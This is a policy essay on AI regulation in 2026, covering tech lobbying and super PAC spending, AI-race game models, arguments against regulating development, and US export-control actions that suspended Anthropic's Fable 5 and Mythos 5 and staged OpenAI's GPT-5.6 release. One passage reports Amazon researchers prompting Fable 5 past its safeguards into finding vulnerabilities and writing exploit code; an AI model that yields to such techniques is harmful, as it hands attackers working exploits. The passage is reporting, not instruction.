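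AI executives have unusually good access to the Trump administration. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. At the White House on 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

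The experts who worried about agenda-setting in 2024 had this kind of agreement in mind. Companies that already have a voluntary scheme can argue that a law is unnecessary, and nobody can fine them for breaking a promise that is only morally binding. But the administration hasn't left the companies entirely alone. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy.

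### What companies spend on lobbying

US law requires companies to disclose their spending on federal lobbying. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up the disclosures of 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations for the first half of 2026. The total was $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier. Between April and June, six of the companies together paid for 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

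The older technology companies spend the most on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic took in $2.11 million about every 16 minutes.

A company that spends little on lobbying may still have a lot of influence. If lobbying is cheap and the rules at stake are worth billions, a company can afford as much of it as it finds useful. The filings list the subjects that companies raised, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed safety supervision and cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. It also sought protection from competition law when it shares information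 with rivals. That protection could help developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour, or it could make it easier for them to agree not to compete.

### Election spending and the New York primary

Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they stay independent of candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs spent a combined total of more than $110 million on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation.

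Leading the Future wants one light federal framework to replace state laws. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First supports stricter regulation. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Both networks include a group that doesn't have to name its donors, so the public filings are incomplete. Public First (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that its main super PAC had received only about $3.4 million in contributions between April and June.

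The table compares the networks' results in November, using the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

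Bores wrote the RAISE Act as a member of New York's state assembly, and Leading the Future made him its first target when he ran for Congress. The attack seemed to backfire. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reported in November that the group had "missed", because the attention helped a candidate who had been far from the front of the field. But Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

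This race therefore doesn't prove that the industry's political spending is ineffective. It isn't strong evidence that the spending works either, because Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Lasher also had the support of Governor Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

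The defeat might still influence other politicians. A legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*, which uses federal filings, shows that more than a fifth of the network's reported election spending went on opposing Bores. Spending that much on a single seat makes more sense if the network also meant to warn other legislators.

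The network also lost financial support because of the warning. Brockman canceled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Another prominent donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

### What the November 2026 midterms changed

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but many of those it backed were running in safe seats, and some had hardly any record on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of their winners would probably have won without them.

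Leading the Future's network lost badly when it entered a difficult race. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who was defeated in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida, but the money did not stop him from then coming out in favour of state AI laws.

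Public First had some important successes. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel both won seats in the House of Representatives. Public opinion was also on the group's side. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

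Stigler's theory applies best when the public isn't paying attention. If voters care enough about an issue to change their vote, a politician who sides with a donor against them may lose more than the donation is worth. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects that on AI, members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's spending. But a law with an impressive name and few duties may satisfy voters, who have less time than lobbyists to read the details.

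It is also easier to stop a federal law than to pass one. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If its chance of surviving each stage is 70%, its overall chance is 34%. If opponents reduce the chance at any one stage to 30%, the overall chance falls to 15%, without their having to persuade anyone at the other two. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 senators. That requirement has also hurt the industry, because a federal law to override state AI laws has to meet it too.

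### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse frontier developers of wanting regulation to shut out their rivals, and also of wanting no regulation at all. These accusations can be true of different companies, but not of the same company on the same bill.

Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. Others make this criticism of Anthropic, which calls for stricter rules and has backed state laws in California and New York. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some members of Congress see Anthropic's campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors.

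A law can put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is a small expense for a frontier developer but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $50 million. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would therefore favour expensive duties that apply to everyone.

SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is a poor way to shut out small competitors. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups pay almost nothing. The law does bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford to comply.

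SB 53 might also benefit Anthropic by requiring competitors to adopt practices it already had. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, two years before SB 53 required one. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies by the time the law passed, so any advantage over them was small. A reputation for safety may help Anthropic more, because it can attract customers and staff.

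Anthropic supported AI regulation in principle but persuaded California legislators to make SB 1047 less demanding, which is awkward for the company's defenders. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to remove the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. It argued, among other things, that officials didn't yet know enough to prescribe good safety practices. Legislators accepted many of its proposals, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

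OpenAI and the donors behind Leading the Future face the second accusation. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PACs. It also says it wants only federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), and a developer can have good reason to prefer one national law to fifty different ones. But until Congress passes a binding federal law, overriding the state laws would leave developers with almost no American rules written for frontier models. The accusation would be much weaker if the campaign's supporters wanted the state laws to stay in force until a federal law with comparable duties replaces them.

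Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against the idea that the whole industry is working to prevent regulation. It is weaker evidence that a developer will accept a rule that burdens it, since the law requires little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. If California revives the independent audits, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support a law that could let outsiders discover, and perhaps publish, its failures.

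## International competition as a limit on regulation

Companies that lobby against AI rules often warn that regulation would let China take the lead. *Regulate or Compete?* (Navigating AI Risks, 2023) showed that American companies made the same argument against privacy and competition laws before they made it about AI. The sixth premise is the more general claim that governments won't restrain their own developers because they want to lead in AI and fear their rivals.

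The premise often runs together three separate claims:

- Companies will move to countries with laxer rules.
- Governments will weaken their rules to keep a lead, even if no company threatens to leave.
- Restraint at home leaves global risk unchanged, because a foreign developer will build the same model anyway.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A government might refuse to regulate companies that cannot relocate. It might also regulate them successfully, only for a foreign rival to take the same risks a few months later. In that case, the regulator had leverage over its own developers, but using it made the public little safer.

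### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

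Suppose enmity is 1 and everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.5. The runner-up scores 0.5 if it takes no precautions, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 without falling behind, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the runner-up's capability were 0.2, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%.

Lower enmity also helps. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can again choose a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. But it does just as well by letting the leader win, which gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

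Suppose n teams are competing and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm from the cut, and each team chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

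The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of capability (µ) and enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

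In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. When enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability take less risk than teams that know only their own. A government that requires developers to publish their progress could therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous.

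Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to work out the effect of a law that binds only one team, a case they didn't consider. Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, µ and e both equal 1, and the law requires one team to be totally safe. If the other team keeps its safety at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, and the regulated team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight. But if the unregulated team knows about the law, its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take as much risk to win. The risk of disaster then falls to 12%, and the regulated team still wins a third of the time. In this model, domestic regulation does reduce global risk, mostly because the rival responds by becoming safer.

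Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less hopeful result with a model in which companies choose how fast to develop AI. Three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds every company. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a hypothetical scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the figures. The companies' White House agreement of September doesn't slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

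People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. As the title indicates, those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the riskier kind. If companies behave the same way, a rule that slows only one developer could make that developer more careless about anything the rule doesn't cover. But participants in a short game don't have regulators, customers or colleagues to answer to.

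### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off racing whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The hunters do best if they all cooperate, but a hunter who expects the others to give up would rather catch a hare alone.

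The table shows one country's payoffs in each game. The stag hunt payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 come from *Against racing to AGI*, which puts the payoff for a mutual race between 0 and 3. The other figures are illustrative.

| What the countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 3 | 6 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

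The two games differ only in the value of winning alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country should race even if it is certain its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and hotlines can therefore solve a stag hunt by building trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, they help only if they are tied to penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

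In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. A country would race because it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage, but an advantage that large would give its rival a reason to go to war to prevent it. A hurried developer may also lose control of the system. A country that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race it might win.

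Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either description can be right. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, each is willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. With still greater fear, both pause without needing any assurance. In an intermediate case, the leading state pauses while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

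The best evidence about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would come from a government that had reliable proof of a rival's restraint. If it raced anyway, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma, and if it held back too, to a stag hunt. No such case exists yet. President Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, but a leader who sees little danger in racing would say the same. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. If so, they may see less to gain from winning alone, as in a stag hunt.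 A serious accident could also turn one game into the other by changing how governments see the danger.

### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin considers development harder to regulate than use because of verification, national self-interest and the breadth of AI's benefits.

In Koonin's view, AI offers no means of verification like those available for nuclear and biological weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, rare materials and nuclear test explosions. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI methods, by contrast, are public, the chips are on sale, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as running a weather forecast.

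But a 70-billion-parameter model is no longer close to the frontier. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 40 times as many, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Perhaps a dozen companies can afford to compete at the frontier, which takes large data centres, a great deal of electricity and thousands of staff. A government knows who these companies are and can demand documents, interview employees or inspect computers inside its territory. Koonin's point is stronger for treaties, because an inspector at a known foreign data centre would still have to find out what the computers were doing. It also gets stronger as a model ages, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best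 closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group. A rule that covers only closed models may therefore prevent a particular misuse for only about four months.

Koonin compares the role of national self-interest in AI and climate change. Countries signed climate agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, then missed or revised their targets when the costs became clear. He expects AI agreements to fare worse, because a country that broke one would gain military power as well as money. He also argues that a treaty would restrain the wrong countries, because democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.

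The climate comparison overlooks that a country burning more coal shares the damage with the whole world, mostly in the future, whereas a country that loses control of an AI system may be the first to suffer. Self-interest therefore gives it a reason for caution at home even without a treaty. Self-interest can also favour agreements on dangers that threaten both sides. Koonin himself recommends narrow deals on AI-designed biological weapons, autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and attacks on nuclear command systems. His argument gives good reason to doubt a comprehensive treaty, but little reason to think that a government can't regulate companies on its own soil.

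Koonin's remaining premise is that too many people benefit from AI for restraint to last. Most citizens would notice no loss if their country gave up nuclear weapons, whereas limits on AI could slow drug discovery, worsen weather forecasts and lower farm yields. Doctors, farmers and teachers would join developers in opposing the limits. Koonin acknowledges public hostility to AI but thinks it is overwhelmingly directed at how people use the technology, not at American leadership in developing it.

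A three-month delay to a new model only postpones such benefits, and hospitals can keep using existing models while they wait. Public hostility is also wider than Koonin allows. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the poll, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result. Voters have also turned against data centres, which developers need for training. According to Bertoldi and Buti's *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (2026), Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia elected Democratic governors in November 2026 who had campaigned against new data centres. A moratorium on building them would slow AI development even if it were adopted because of electricity bills or noise.

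Koonin's conclusion is also narrower than the sixth premise. He wants American developers to keep detailed records of tests and incidents and make them available to the government, and he sees merit in supervisors who can require fixes before a danger becomes public. These measures would give a regulator some leverage over development, but Koonin denies that they could stop the rest of the world from building dangerous systems.

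### Whether a developer can leave

Koonin says a company that found supervision intolerable could relocate or release its models openly. To escape a country's rules entirely, it would have to move its staff and data centres and give up its customers there.

The need to keep customers is the biggest obstacle to avoiding regulation by relocating. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so it would still cover an American company that moved to Singapore but kept selling in France. Only rules on training and internal use depend mainly on location.

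Data centres are also hard to move. Bertoldi and Buti doubt that technology companies could move them on a large scale even between American states. The companies need suitable sites, and governors of the remaining Republican states would risk losing re-election if they accepted a huge influx. Moving abroad would add problems with visas, foreign electricity supplies and American permission to export chips. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A developer that left America would therefore move away from most of its investors, and some of its researchers would probably join a competitor instead of emigrating.

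The delay from moving abroad may hurt a developer more than the expense. If a move interrupted training for six months, the developer would lose six months to every American rival that stayed. A rule that delayed all of them by three months would be less damaging. A threat to leave is more credible when it concerns new investment, since a company can keep its existing data centres and build the next one elsewhere. The government may then lose some construction and tax revenue, but its regulators still have power over the company.

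Releasing a model openly is easier than moving to another country, but a company that gives a model away loses much of the income that would have paid for the next one. Open release also doesn't exempt the company from rules on training, and a law can restrict the release itself.

Moving to exploit laxer rules is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies have to weigh this danger against fragmentation, in which every country has different rules and companies must satisfy them all. Countries with similar interests may form a club with common rules, which reduces both problems among the members and creates a combined market that is harder for a company to abandon. But Lancieri expects the high stakes and differing interests to obstruct such clubs and push countries towards isolation.

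An international alliance can also weaken its members' rules. In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected partly because they feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

### China's rules and the American lead

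China has had binding AI rules since 2022, although warnings about China often assume that its companies face none. That year, it began to require security assessments of recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Navigating AI Risks describes a draft on generative AI that would restrict what chatbots could say and make their developers liable. The final rules, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China but not research inside a company. China also overhauled the regulation of its technology industry in 2021, which wiped about $1 trillion off the market value of its companies.

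China's rules on chatbots are good evidence that a government can want to lead in technology and still impose expensive rules on its own companies. They are much weaker evidence that China would slow frontier development for safety, because they are largely about political control of information and don't cover internal research.

Estimates of the American lead vary. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Trump put the lead at a year or more. The Next Web, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has fallen to 2.7%, though a small gap in scores can still take months to close. The gap also depends on which models are compared. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude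 Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

America's seven-month lead over China leaves room for some regulation. Suppose an American law delays every new model by three months and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. If American companies can train the next model during the wait, the lead shrinks once, to four months. If they can't start the next model until the wait ends, they lose three months with each generation and fall behind at the third. The 51 extra months in Gan's common rule are more than seven times the lead. The United States could impose modest delays on its own, but a slowdown of several years would need China's cooperation.

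Part of China's progress may depend on American releases. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for those outputs, so the American lead would shrink by less than the full delay. Benchmark scores can't show how large this effect is, because they measure a model's abilities without identifying their source. Distillation can also weaken a government's reason to let its companies race, since a lead is worth less if rivals can copy the new capabilities within months.

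*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments weaken or postpone their rules in the hope of staying ahead, and calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". American policy since 2025 fits that description, though rivalry may not be the only cause. Bertoldi and Buti say Trump also needs the boom in AI investment to keep the economy growing, and would have that reason to resist regulation even if China had no AI industry.

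### American pressure on Europe

Governments can also try to weaken each other's rules. After the European Commission announced its fine against Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The threat was serious because Trump can raise tariffs on European goods, and as ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* points out, he keeps that power after the midterms.

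The Commission did not visibly retreat. It went on to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office. Google changed its search results despite the president's support.

These events show that American threats didn't stop enforcement, but not whether it would have been tougher without them. The fine was far below the 10% of worldwide turnover that the Digital Markets Act allows, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Without the threats, the Commission might also have opened proceedings sooner or chosen different cases. A clearer test will come if the Commission has to decide whether to fine an American frontier developer or order a model off the market.

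### Attempts at international agreement

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU hopes that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants to work with Congress, while Virkkunen is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which several European campaign groups support.

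The elections have not removed the main obstacle. The president still conducts American foreign policy, and Trump has threatened to veto new AI regulation. Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Some proposals would go further than a pact by putting advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as American officials once proposed for atomic energy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that these proposals face some of the same obstacles, and suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as a first step.

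The United States and China have made some progress in cooperating on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks. Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said they also favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them (Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

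None of these commitments requires either country to delay a model, so they fit Koonin's view that countries comply when compliance demands little of them. They would also be sensible first steps in a stag hunt. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and shared testing methods would make it easier to check a more demanding agreement later. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which suggests that a country may discuss limits more readily while it believes it is ahead.

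## Export controls and other national-security powers

The US government restrained American AI developers in the summer of 2026 despite its rivalry with China. It used an export-control letter to make Anthropic switch off its two most capable models three days after their release, and later that month it used an informal request to get OpenAI to hold back a new model from the public. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that made the review of new models voluntary.

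### The executive order of 2 June

The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the draft executive order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The version that President Trump signed in private on 2 June gave officials up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft.

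Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director relies on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

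The order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. This falls short of a ban, because another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

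At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its other models stayed available.

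Anthropic objected the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic thought the flaw was too minor to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

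The technique came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

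Officials may have had other reasons too. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

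On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he cited "significant progress" in daily talks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the list contained about 100 companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was not restored and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

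The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards), and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

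### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

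OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration gave it a green light, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Yet Lutnick had announced a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

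Unlike Anthropic, which had faced an order backed by penalties, OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. The voluntary process therefore has a threat behind it. OpenAI said the request changed its plans, so the government's leverage kept almost everyone outside the company from using the model for 13 days.

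### A confidential framework and a request about British testers

The administration finished its framework for testing new models by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It showed the framework to companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News.

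Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That doesn't explain why they would also hide the procedure, including who decides, by when, and how a developer can contest the result.

In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some American organisations. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and The Indian Express later reported that a minister had said British testers had access to the latest models.

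UK AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill, so an informal request from Washington can be enough to end it. That increases American influence over developers and reduces Britain's. It may also leave models less thoroughly tested, because a second team can find flaws that the first one missed. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

### Whether access to a model is an export

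Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

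The legal basis for that breadth is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a military-intelligence regulation that concerns users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation does not seem to justify cutting off a French hospital or a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

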